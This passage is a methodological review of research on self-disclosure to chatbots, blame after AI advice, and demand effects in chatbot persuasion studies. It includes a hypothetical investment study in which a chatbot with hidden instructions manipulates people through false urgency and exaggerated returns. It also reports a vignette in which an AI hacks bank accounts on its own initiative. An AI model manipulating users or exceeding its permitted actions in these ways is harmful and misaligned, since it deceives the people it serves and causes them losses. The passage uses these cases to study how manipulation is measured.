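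Gratch and colleagues wanted to know whether an animated interviewer could be friendly enough to encourage people to talk without making them feel judged. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each talked aloud with SimSensei, an animated woman. She asks easy opening questions, then questions about symptoms, such as how easily the person sleeps, and finally cheerful ones. She nods, smiles and says she is sorry to hear bad news.

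The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, SimSensei. They told the others that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, software controlled SimSensei in some sessions and a hidden operator did so in others.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement. Those who believed they had talked to a computer scored 16.5 on average, and those who believed a human operator controlled the interviewer scored 18.6. The test statistic implies a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations (the paper reports 0.75, which does not fit its other numbers). The first group also scored slightly lower on a scale of impression management, which lists common failings, such as lying when necessary. People who deny nearly all of them are probably trying to appear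 in a good light. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score.

One participant who had heard about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The remark points to a weakness in the design, because an unseen stranger watching through a camera may be more unsettling than a doctor across a desk. The experiment therefore shows only that people prefer a machine to a hidden observer, not to an ordinary human interviewer.

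Gratch and colleagues also analysed only 154 of the 239 participants. They dropped sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed or the software had failed, and people who gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer. Dropping people for their beliefs can undo the benefit of random assignment. For instance, if the most suspicious participants in the group told that an operator controlled the interviewer did not believe it, removing them would leave that group more trusting than the other.

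The researchers acknowledge that they relied on people's own reports of how willing they felt to disclose, and had no objective measure of what they disclosed. The University of Southern California, where the team worked, reported that people "were more honest about their symptoms" when they believed no human was observing. That claim goes further than the evidence because nobody had checked the symptoms against another source, although people who fear judgement less may well be more honest.

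### Social presence and the wish to look good

The features that make a machine easy to talk to can also create social presence, the sense of being with another social being. People who feel this may want to impress the machine, which can produce social desirability bias, a form of reporting bias in which people give answers that make them look good. This bias differs from the politeness described earlier, in which people flatter the machine rather than themselves.

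Kang and Morie (2013) cite an experiment with a television guide that illustrates the bias. People had to choose between an educational documentary and an entertainment programme. They gave the more respectable answer more often when an animated character asked the question than when they read it as text or only heard it.

Kang and Morie tested whether an animated character could get people to present themselves as less virtuous by admitting faults of its own. They asked 294 people online about minor wrongdoing, using either the character or a text questionnaire. In half the cases, each question followed a confession by the interviewer, such as "People lie. I tell lies too if I have to." Neither the character nor the confessions significantly changed how virtuous people claimed to be. The character had no facial expressions, so it may have created too little social presence to affect their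 answers.

The researchers did find that, among people who met the confessing character, those who worried most about their public image gave less flattering answers about themselves than those who worried less, averaging 4.58 and 4.95 respectively on a seven-point scale. They found no such difference in the other three conditions. Across four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one difference this unlikely (p = 0.024) about 9% of the time. Kang and Morie call the findings preliminary. They also concede that in an earlier experiment, where people gave more personal answers to a character that talked about itself, they may have taken its confessions as a demand to confess in return. That would be a demand effect, which is difficult to tell apart from reciprocity.

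People can also disclose more to a chatbot while presenting themselves more favorably. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of automated interviewers, describes a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational survey chatbots drew more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias. A woman chatting with a survey bot about her diet may mention her weight, her mother's diabetes and the gym she joined in January, but leave out that she stopped going in February. Counting her personal details would make her seem very open, because the count would not capture what she left out.

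Social desirability bias may also change as people get to know a machine. Gratch and colleagues mention a study of repeated conversations in which it grew over time among patients who talked with an animated character and shrank among those who used a text-based system. If the same holds for current chatbots, a single session with a talking chatbot will understate the bias among regular users.

### The same partner introduced as a human or as an AI

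The simplest way to test whether people hold back from humans or from machines is to keep the conversation the same and change only what participants are told about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz used this design to challenge the idea that people treat programs much as they treat people. Their participants held a typed conversation with a scripted computer, which the researchers described either as a program or as a person in the next room.

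*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 2025 study with a similar design by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Each of 22 adults exchanged typed messages with two chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both were the same program, which followed a fixed script instead of using a language model and asked about health, work, social life and personal goals.

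People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, even though most of them suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction itself, rather than a belief in a human partner, made them respond more socially. Alternatively, people who met both versions may have seen what the researchers were comparing and played along. The researchers accept that a wish to meet expectations may have influenced behaviour. However, people rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it.

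In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues ran a much larger test with text from a language model. Their 492 participants were students in Germany who believed they were getting to know a partner online. The participants used a shortened version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of personal questions and read each other's answers. The researchers had prepared all the partners' answers in advance, and they added random pauses to make the exchange seem live. Some answers came from six students who had answered in a laboratory, and others from Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers had told in one sentence to invent six students and answer for them.

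In the part of the research that varied the label, everyone answered eight "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. The researchers told 164 people that their partner was human and 170 that it was an AI, and the label was false for about half of each group. Afterwards, people rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles. Closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with the AI label, closeness rose by about one point during the conversation.

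People also wrote less to a partner labelled as an AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198, but their words were just as personal. Kleinert and colleagues used software to measure the share of words that referred to oneself, emotions or social life, and the score was 34.1 for both labels. The AI label therefore seems to have reduced people's effort more than their openness. However, the "AI" gave a name, a home town and a degree subject, which was odd for a partner with that label, and people may react differently to a chatbot that speaks as a chatbot.

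The table sets these results beside those for the animated interviewer.

| Source | Measure | Result when the label was "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Own rating of fear of judgement | Lower |
| Dolan | Number of words | Fewer |
| Dolan | Strength of emotion in the answers | Greater |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Number of words | Fewer |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Share of personal, emotional and social words | No clear difference |
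| Kleinert and colleagues | Own rating of closeness | Lower |

The results are compatible if people try harder for a human and also fear a human's judgement more. People have little to be ashamed of when they describe a treasured memory or a career goal, so the extra effort produces longer answers. But when the topic is depression or drug use, fear could outweigh effort and make people say less to a human. No experiment in the table varied both the label and how shameful the topic was, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

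### Whether a language model's confidences invite more

The other half of the research by Kleinert and colleagues bears on reciprocity. The researchers told all participants that their partner was human, but varied whether students or a language model had written the answers. They had predicted that human answers would create more closeness, particularly on emotional topics. After deep talk, participants instead felt closer to the language model's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). After small talk, there was no significant difference.

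The model's answers, given as invented students, disclosed more than those of real students. They scored 38.0 on a measure of words about the self, emotions and social life, compared with 32.3 for the human answers. Participants scored 34.8 on the same measure when they read the model's answers and 33.3 when they read human ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants also tended to disclose more when their partner did, with a correlation of 0.18, which Kleinert and colleagues see as a sign of reciprocity.

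The evidence for that interpretation is weak. A correlation of 0.18 means the partner's disclosure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the participant's. The 164 people in the analysis also read only 12 different sets of answers, six from the model and six from students. The researchers did not assign disclosure at random, so other differences between the model's answers and the students', such as warmth or better prose, would vary along with it. People also saw the partner's answer to a question only after submitting their own, so the partner's disclosure could influence only their later answers.

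A direct test would randomly assign the same language model either to confide something before each question or to make an equally long and friendly remark about something else. Readers who could not see the model's side of the conversation would then judge how intimate the answers were. If confiding still led to more intimate answers, imitation of the model's length and tone would be a much less likely cause. The experiment should include a model that openly speaks as an AI, because the model in the deep-talk study "confided" a student's invented memories, and a chatbot that admits to being software has no childhood memories to share.

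### What the measures of disclosure count

Word counts are hard to interpret as a measure of self-disclosure. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 15 university students talked aloud with an interviewer based on a version of GPT-4o, then discussed the experience with a human researcher. Their typical answer was almost the same length in both conversations (18.4 and 18.6 words), but they told the researcher that they had felt less social pressure from the bot and had given it shallower answers. Without that pressure, people may be less afraid to admit something but also less inclined to put effort into an explanation.

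The interviewer was partly responsible. It asked for an example or more detail about what a student had just said in fewer than 5% of its 428 turns, and in 27% it only acknowledged the answer. It often asked several questions at once, and students answered only the first. The human conversation covered a different topic and always came second, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as a control. The similar word counts therefore can't show how the students would have answered the same questions from a person.

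Counting particular kinds of words brings a researcher closer to the content, but the software that Kleinert and colleagues used does not measure how private that content is. "I love my friends and we laugh a lot" would score very high, while "Hepatitis diagnosis in March, second course of treatment now" would score close to zero, even though most people would find it much harder to tell a stranger. Human readers can judge intimacy better, but they too see only what a person chose to write.

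A third approach counts details that could identify someone. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had 188 people in the United States chat by text with a chatbot based on OpenAI's models about using AI in job interviews, which is a mildly sensitive subject because some people hide it. After the chat, 66 submitted the transcript as it was, 62 could edit it freely, and 60 could edit it with software that underlined names, dates, employers and similar details and offered a vaguer wording or a placeholder for each.

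People with the software removed 41% of the identifying details. People who edited freely ended up with 3% more than they started with, partly because some added information. Their final transcripts contained about 0.26 identifying details per message, compared with 0.11 for those with the software and 0.25 for those who could not edit. Yet the three groups reported similar comfort with sharing personal information, and the two editing groups felt equally in control of their privacy.

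Li and colleagues conclude that people had overshared because they didn't realize what they were giving away or because leaving the text alone was easiest. If so, a researcher who took the details in the unedited transcripts as a sign of trust in the chatbot would be wrong about many of them. But people may also have inferred from the underlining what the researchers hoped to see, and accepting a suggestion took one click, so they may have deleted some details they were happy to share. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show that people overshare more with chatbots than with human interviewers.

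The edits also show how little a transcript reveals about whether a disclosure is true. One person who was editing freely changed a year from 2018 to 2023. They may have been correcting a mistake or giving a false date to protect their identity, and either year would count as one identifying detail.

People's ratings of their own openness may reflect how a conversation felt, but someone who has left out the most embarrassing part can sincerely feel very open about the rest. Many survey researchers therefore prefer to count admissions of specific behaviour, such as drug use, and treat a higher count as more honest. This is reasonable when people have a strong motive to hide the behaviour and little motive to invent it. The assumption is less safe for the number of sexual partners, which some people may exaggerate.

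### When a chatbot and a human interviewer get different answers

Suppose a maternity clinic wants to know how many of its patients smoke. It randomly assigns 2,000 pregnant women to tell either a chatbot or a human interviewer whether they have smoked in the past three days. In the chatbot group, 180 of 1,000 say yes, compared with 120 of 1,000 in the interviewer group. The gap of six percentage points is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The clinic might conclude that the women were more honest with the chatbot.

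The reported rate depends on three quantities, however:

reported rate = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of women who really smoked, a is the share of smokers who admit it, and f is the share of non-smokers who say yes. Random assignment makes p about equal in the two groups, but we still can't tell whether the chatbot raised a, which would make the answers more truthful, or f, which would make them less truthful.

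A chatbot could record non-smokers as smokers. If it opens with a sympathetic story about cravings, a woman might reciprocate with a story about the cigarettes she gave up last year, and the software might count her as a smoker. Others might carelessly type yes when asked if they smoke, because they feel less obliged to give a machine their attention.

To decide, the clinic needs a record that doesn't depend on what the women say. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which stays in saliva for a few days, so a saliva test covers roughly the same period as the question. The table gives two sets of invented test results, and both fit the answers exactly.

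| Invented numbers, per 1,000 women | Said they smoked | Smoked, according to the test | Smokers who said yes | Non-smokers who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If women hid smoking from the interviewer** | | | | |
| Human interviewer | 120 | 200 | 118 | 2 |
| Chatbot | 180 | 200 | 176 | 4 |
| **If the chatbot drew false admissions** | | | | |
| Human interviewer | 120 | 125 | 115 | 5 |
| Chatbot | 180 | 125 | 120 | 60 |

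In the first case, 88% of smokers told the chatbot the truth and only 59% told the interviewer, so the chatbot's higher rate is more accurate. In the second case, smokers were almost equally frank with both, but a third of the admissions to the chatbot were false. The interviewer's 12% is very close to the true figure of 12.5%.

The clinic has to match each woman's test to her own answer, because the totals can agree even when individual answers are wrong. If 180 women in the chatbot group had smoked and only 120 of them said so, but 60 non-smokers also said they had smoked, the reported rate of 18% would be correct. A midwife relying on the answers would still miss a third of the smokers and offer help with quitting to 60 women who didn't need it.

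The test can mislead because nicotine patches and e-cigarettes also produce cotinine, so the clinic would have to ask about those separately. Women who expect a saliva test also have a reason to tell the truth to any interviewer, which would hide the difference the clinic wants to measure. The clinic should therefore ask for consent to the test only after the interview. It should also compare how many women refuse in each group, because those who have just falsely denied smoking have the most reason to refuse.

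## Blame after following a machine's advice

What people say about a chatbot's influence can depend on how its advice turned out. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on others or on circumstances, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice may accuse it of manipulation, while someone who makes money by following the same advice may say the decision was their own. If the two conversations were identical, at least one of these answers is a poor measure of what the chatbot did.

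### The self-serving bias with people and with computers

In *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008) give the example of drivers who blame an accident on the weather or other motorists but credit their own skill for a narrow escape. They argue that the bias has several causes, which often work together.

One cause of self-serving bias is the wish to protect one's self-worth. In one experiment, people were more self-serving about their test results when told the test was well established than when told it was new and unproven. Another cause is the wish to impress others, though this can also make people modest. In another experiment, people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought the rest of the group would not see their answers. The bias can also come from ordinary reasoning. People plan for success and usually expect it, so when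 they do everything they thought necessary and still fail, it makes sense to look for an outside cause.

Participants who blame a chatbot to avoid looking foolish in front of the researchers are giving an answer they don't believe. This is reporting bias, and anonymous answers should reduce it. Participants who are protecting their self-worth may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the chatbot tricked them, in which case they will give the same answer in private.

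In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Moon and Nass found that people were less inclined to blame a computer for a failure when its style resembled their own personality. Moon reported in *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) that people who had disclosed personal information to a computer also blamed it less when things went badly.

If this is also true of language models, it is a problem for studies that compare chatbots by how often people accuse them of manipulation. Suppose two chatbots manipulate people equally, but one first gets them to talk about their families. Fewer people might accuse that chatbot, and a developer could mistake it for the safer one. *Effect of anthropomorphic design and hierarchical status*, a study of intelligent vehicles, similarly found that a more human-like system made users hold themselves more accountable for both successes and failures.

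Other tests of the self-serving bias with machines have been small and inconclusive. In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) asked 30 students to imagine successes and failures with the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. They found no general self-serving bias, but concluded that people blame themselves when they ask the assistant for help and don't find what they need, and blame the assistant when it interrupts them with a useless tip. Neither of the differences behind this conclusion was statistically significant.

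*Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022) came closer to the situation in a chatbot study, because participants actually did a task and the researchers chose the result at random. Thirty-one students went on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app that helped them find their way. Regardless of performance, some then read that they had come first out of 74 players and others that they had come 68th. They rated how much they had felt in control of the game and whether the app had acted deliberately.

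The result of the game had no significant effect on either rating, though winners may have felt more in control (p = 0.06). Less sociable students saw less intention in the app after losing than after winning, the opposite of what we would expect if they blamed it for the loss. With 31 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation. The students never said whose fault the result was, and someone can think an app acted deliberately without blaming it.

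### Excuses, cover and denial

Blame can affect a study in three ways. In a hypothetical experiment, participants divide £10 between themselves and a charity after a chatbot has argued that they should keep it all. The researchers count how many keep the money and ask everyone how much the chatbot influenced them.

Some people will blame the chatbot as an excuse. A woman who had always meant to keep the £10 feels embarrassed when she has to explain herself, and says the chatbot talked her into it. Her excuse raises the rating of the chatbot's influence but doesn't change the number of people who keep the money, because she would have kept it anyway.

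Others will use the chatbot as an excuse. Suppose a man thinks keeping the money is selfish, and would have given half of it away without the chatbot. After the conversation he still thinks it is selfish, but he keeps the money because he can now share the responsibility with an adviser. The number of selfish choices goes up, and the count is accurate because the chatbot did affect what he did. But the effect was social, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the chatbot's arguments convinced him.

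The third possibility is denial. People whom the chatbot convinced may say they had already made up their minds, because they want to seem independent and competent. Denial lowers the rating of the chatbot's influence but, like an excuse, does not change the choice. It is most likely when people are pleased with the result. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) suggest in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* that people who delegate much of a task to a language model still see themselves as the main creator of the work. Their paper is a short commentary and does not test the idea.

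Excuses and denial shift people's ratings of the chatbot's influence in opposite directions, so an average near the middle of the scale might combine two groups of inaccurate answers. A researcher can avoid both problems by comparing people's choices with a control group's instead of asking how much the chatbot influenced them. But if the control group received no advice, the difference may still partly reflect the advised group's ability to share responsibility with the chatbot.

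Research on dishonesty makes it plausible that people use machines as cover. Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people who could earn money by lying were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI system than when they made it themselves. According to a summary in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people were also more dishonest when they set the system a goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. It is easier to deny having asked for a lie after telling a system to maximise profit than after writing a rule to report a false number.

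Unlike someone who delegates a task, a person who takes advice still has to act. Leib and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people lied more for money after reading AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty. They felt they shared as much responsibility with an AI adviser as with a human one. This fits the idea that advice provides cover, but the advice may also have persuaded some people that lying was acceptable.

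To test whether the chatbot convinced participants or only gave them an excuse, researchers could ask them privately whether they think the selfish choice is right, or which choice they would recommend to a friend. Participants who were convinced should recommend keeping the money, while those who only wanted an excuse have no reason to. Researchers could also tell a random half of the participants that anyone who sees their choice will also learn what the chatbot advised, and tell the rest that nobody will learn about the advice. If more people keep the money when others will know about the advice, part of the effect comes from having an excuse to show them.

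### Judging other people who used an AI

Leib and colleagues used real money to test whether people accept advice as an excuse. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Before choosing, some read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, urging them to be either selfish or generous, and others read nothing. The researchers then gave 633 Americans 70 points each and let them spend up to 20 to punish a given choice. Each point spent took three points from the person who had made that choice.

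These evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.3 on those who had followed selfish advice and 6.1 on those who had ignored generous advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced a person's punishment by about a fifth, from a loss of about 16 points to about 13. Advice from an AI reduced punishment about as much as advice from a human, with evaluators spending an average of 4.33 and 4.35 points.

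The evaluators also rated how responsibility was divided between the person and the adviser, from 0 (all on the person) through 50 (equal) to 100. When a selfish person had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but did not punish people who had followed an AI any more harshly. Leib and colleagues offer several reasons for this mismatch. Punishment cost the evaluators money while giving an opinion was free, and they could punish only the person, not the adviser. The difference in responsibility may also have been too small to affect punishment.

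The published averages support that last explanation. Selfish people who had followed advice differed from those who had ignored it by about 20 points in responsibility and about 1.8 points in punishment. At that rate, a two-point gap in responsibility would change the punishment by less than 0.2 points. The experiment measured the difference in punishment between AI and human advice with a margin of error of about 0.3, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The result still shows that a small difference in what people say about responsibility poorly predicts what they will do.

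People also blame an AI more when it chose the harmful act itself than when a user ordered it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read short stories about a theft and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In the first story, a user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty readers gave the AI an average rating of 78 and the user 45. In another experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the average ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

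The researchers then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, readers rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. When the AI explicitly ordered the hacking, the person's blame fell by only about seven points, to about 87. This version is the most like a manipulation study, where the machine also gives advice and the person acts. However, hacking is a serious crime, and people may be more forgiving of someone who took bad advice about a loan or a diet.

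Carro and Lagnado also found that when they added the AI's developer to the story, readers blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same. A questionnaire that mentions a chatbot's developer may therefore get different answers about the user from one that doesn't, even if the conversations were identical.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that removing one of the parties people can blame can also change how they divide the fault. In their study, 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 36% put some of the fault on the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person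 and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three jurors at first gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| After the jurors could no longer blame the AI | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror gave the company all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
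| Another raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| A third raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the company's | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should answer for everything its AI does, both the second and third jurors moved blame to the wrong people. By that standard, Nguyen and colleagues found that blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the cases where jurors had first blamed the AI. If raising every share in proportion counts as neutral, the figure falls to 27%. Even 27% may be too high, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without the new instruction.

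If a chatbot study's questions let participants blame only themselves or the company behind the chatbot, those who mainly blame the chatbot have to choose one of these instead. Researchers could then mistake their answers for guilt or for anger at the company.

### Judging oneself

The evaluators, readers and jurors in these experiments were judging other people, so they had nothing to lose. A participant who has just lost money on a chatbot's advice has their own reputation and self-respect to protect, and so might blame the machine more than an onlooker would.

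In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined working on loan applications at a bank with either an AI system or a human colleague. In the scenario, an audit found that the team had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't identify which member had caused it. Participants moved a slider to show how much of the responsibility was theirs. In the first experiment, with 302 people, they assigned themselves an average of 48 points out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a human.

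In another experiment, 601 people judged either themselves or an employee called Jo in the same situation.

| Share of responsibility, out of 100 | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| Judging Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

In Nyilasy and colleagues' table, people gave themselves eight to ten points less responsibility than they gave Jo, whoever the partner was. Having an AI partner raised the human's share by about the same amount whether that human was the participant or Jo. The two effects therefore seem to exist side by side, although Nyilasy and colleagues say that the effect of having an AI partner was strong enough to override the self-serving bias.

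The slider makes this rise hard to interpret. It divided a fixed total between two parties, so anyone who thought an AI could bear little responsibility had to give more to the human, and could move the slider towards themselves without feeling any guiltier. Another of the experiments supports this reading. People saw the AI as much less free to make its own choices than a human colleague, and those who saw a larger difference put more responsibility on the human. Separate scales for each party, like those Carro and Lagnado used, would show whether people blamed themselves more or only blamed the AI less.

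In the first experiment, answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI (standard deviation 33 points) than when it was a human (24 points), which the averages don't show. Some people probably took nearly all the responsibility while others put nearly all of it on the machine. A chatbot study could therefore include both people who excuse the chatbot and people who use it as a scapegoat.

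Perceived freedom of choice may also explain why the recent experiments seem to disagree. Readers blamed the AI more than its user when it had chosen the crime itself, and less when it had followed orders. In the bank experiments, people saw the AI as a tool with limited freedom and put more of the responsibility on the human. If this explanation is right, people may accuse a chatbot of manipulation less often than a human who used the same tactics, because they doubt that a machine can intend anything. Chatbots would then seem less manipulative than human persuaders in studies that rely on accusations.

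Nobody in the bank experiments had followed real advice or lost anything, and those are the conditions that matter most in a manipulation study. It is easy to accept responsibility for an imaginary loan, and participants may have wanted to seem like conscientious employees. The treasure hunt involved a real task but was too small to settle the question. To find out how people assign blame after a language model has actually influenced them, researchers would need to vary both the advice and its outcome.

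### Separating blame from influence after a loss

Some manipulation tests use investment tasks, which researchers can easily get wrong. Suppose researchers give each participant £10 to invest after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot has hidden instructions to push one fund by creating false urgency and exaggerating the likely returns. The researchers then tell everyone that their investment has lost money and ask whether the chatbot manipulated them. Sixty per cent of the participants say it did.

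This figure could mean that most people recognised the chatbot's tactics, or that most were annoyed about losing money and wanted someone to blame. The researchers can't tell which, because everyone used the same chatbot and got the same result.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to the pushy chatbot or to a neutral one that describes all the funds fairly. It would also randomly assign them to learn that they had made money, learn that they had lost money, or answer the question before learning either. With 200 people in each of the six groups, the results might look like this.

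| Invented numbers: people who say the chatbot manipulated them | Asked before the result | Told they made money | Told they lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy chatbot | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Neutral chatbot | 22% | 10% | 40% |
| Difference between the chatbots | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

The bottom row compares people who had the same result but different chatbots. The pushy chatbot's behaviour raised the share of people who said it had manipulated them by 20 percentage points. Reading across a row shows the effect of the result. People who lost money were 30 points more likely to accuse the same chatbot than people who made money. Compared with the answers given before the result, a loss added 18 points, which would fit excuses, and a gain removed 12, which would fit denial. Among people who lost money, 40% accused even the neutral chatbot, so readers can conclude little from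 the original figure of 60% alone.

A control group doesn't solve the problem if the results of the investments are real. The pushy chatbot recommends a bad fund, so its users will lose money more often. Suppose 80% of them lose money, compared with 20% of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Using the percentages in the table, 54% of the first group and 16% of the second will say that the chatbot manipulated them. The difference is now 38 points:

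recorded difference = difference at equal results + effect of a loss × difference in the share who lost

recorded difference = 20 + 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 38

Nearly half of the recorded difference comes from the losses. The researchers would report that people detected the manipulation much more often than they really did.

These percentages measure only perceived manipulation, so the researchers should measure influence by which fund people choose. If 70% of those who talked to the pushy chatbot chose its fund, compared with 45% of those who talked to the neutral one, its tactics raised the share by 25 percentage points. People chose before they knew the result, so blame after a loss can't have affected this difference. Some may still have taken a risk because they could share responsibility for it with the chatbot.

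The researchers should also randomly assign a result to every participant, whichever fund the participant chose. If they analysed only the participants who followed the chatbot's advice, they would lose the benefit of random assignment, because those people may be unusually trusting and slow to make accusations.

Accusations can rise after a loss for reasons other than blame shifting. If a fund that the chatbot called safe loses half its value, a reasonable person will reconsider the chatbot's advice, and may remember being rushed and realise only then that it was manipulating them. If this explained the rise, a loss should increase accusations against the pushy chatbot more than against the neutral one. In the table, a loss adds 18 points for both chatbots, which suggests blame or general suspicion rather than a better memory of the chatbot's tactics.

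Researchers could remove most of this uncertainty by telling participants, truthfully, that a lottery decides whether each investment gains or loses money. A loss would then be no evidence of bad advice, so any extra accusations from the losers would be much easier to attribute to blame. Researchers would also not have to give people false results, as happened in the treasure hunt. But people might take the chatbot's advice less seriously if they know the outcome depends on luck, so researchers should explain the lottery only after everyone has invested.

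Asking before the result is simpler, and is enough if researchers only want a rating of the chatbot that the result can't affect. However, a question about manipulation can make people suspicious and change how they answer later questions. Someone who has just said that the chatbot did not manipulate them may also stick to that answer after a loss to seem consistent. Asking different people before and after the result is therefore safer than asking the same people twice.

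## Telling participants what the chatbot is and what it wants

Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them can make them suspicious, and so can telling them what it is or what it is for. To test how much participants' answers depend on what they know, researchers have told randomly assigned groups different things about the study or the chatbot.

### Whether participants try to confirm the hypothesis

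The psychologist Martin Orne warned about demand effects in 1962. He argued that participants try to be "good subjects" who pick up the researcher's expectations from the recruitment notice, the staff and the materials and then try to confirm them (as described in Mummolo and Peterson, 2018, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*). Other psychologists have suggested that some participants do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants, and that others don't care.

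Mummolo and Peterson tested Orne's idea by telling random groups of participants what the researchers expected to find. If people want to help, an experiment should produce a larger effect among those who know the hypothesis:

added demand effect = (treatment − control, hypothesis revealed) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not revealed)

They used this method on five well-known political science experiments, in surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants chose between two news items, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. Some participants read only the instructions, while others also read a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. In a second version, some read that the researchers expected people to choose the less friendly outlet, because people say they want to hear other points of view.

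In the first survey, participants who had read the full hypothesis were 14 to 19 percentage points more likely to pick it out of a list later. But knowing the hypothesis did not make the experimental effects larger, whichever result the researchers said they expected.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five. It made no detectable difference among people from a survey company, who seemed to pay less attention. Some participants can evidently produce a demand effect, but they don't seem to do so without payment.

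Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They recruited 2,254 people from Prolific, which also supplied the participants for the large persuasion experiments of 2025. In one experiment people divided money, in another they judged a moral dilemma, and in the third the researchers tried to change their attitudes towards a social group. Revealing the hypothesis changed what people thought each study was about, but not what they did or the attitudes they reported. The third experiment is the most relevant here because persuasive chatbots are also meant to change attitudes.

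Very small demand effects can matter in large studies. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) put strong pressure on participants in classic economic experiments to see whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could manipulate the results. The pressure never removed or reversed a real effect, but in the larger online samples it sometimes produced a statistically significant effect where there should have been none.

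Two other studies did find that people's beliefs about a study affected its results. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) led people to believe that they were evaluating a keyboard based on research, which improved both their typing and their ratings of the keyboard. Participants may have tried harder to please the researchers, or they may have typed more confidently because they expected a better keyboard. In either case, participants' beliefs can affect even objective measures such as typing performance.

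In the second study, *When Reported Intentions Don’t Match Behavior*, Ji (2026) told some of the 531 participants that the study was about persuasion. Those participants reported a stronger intention than the others to look for information about prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but not yet in the diabetic range), but they were no more likely to look for it. Stated intentions also predicted behaviour less well among people who were more aware of the hypothesis.

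The topic may explain why Ji found a demand effect and Mummolo and Peterson did not. People asked whether they want to know more about their health can easily say yes, which is both the responsible answer and the one the researcher hopes for. One of the political experiments asked whether a white supremacist group should be allowed to hold a rally, and people have their own opinions to express about that. Most of the policy questions in chatbot experiments are more like the rally question than the health question, which is a reason to expect fairly small demand effects.

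On the other hand, participants can guess the purpose of a chatbot experiment more easily, because they answer the same question twice, whereas participants in most of the political experiments answered only once. If most participants work out the hypothesis, telling them what it is will change the result little, even if the original result already includes a demand effect.

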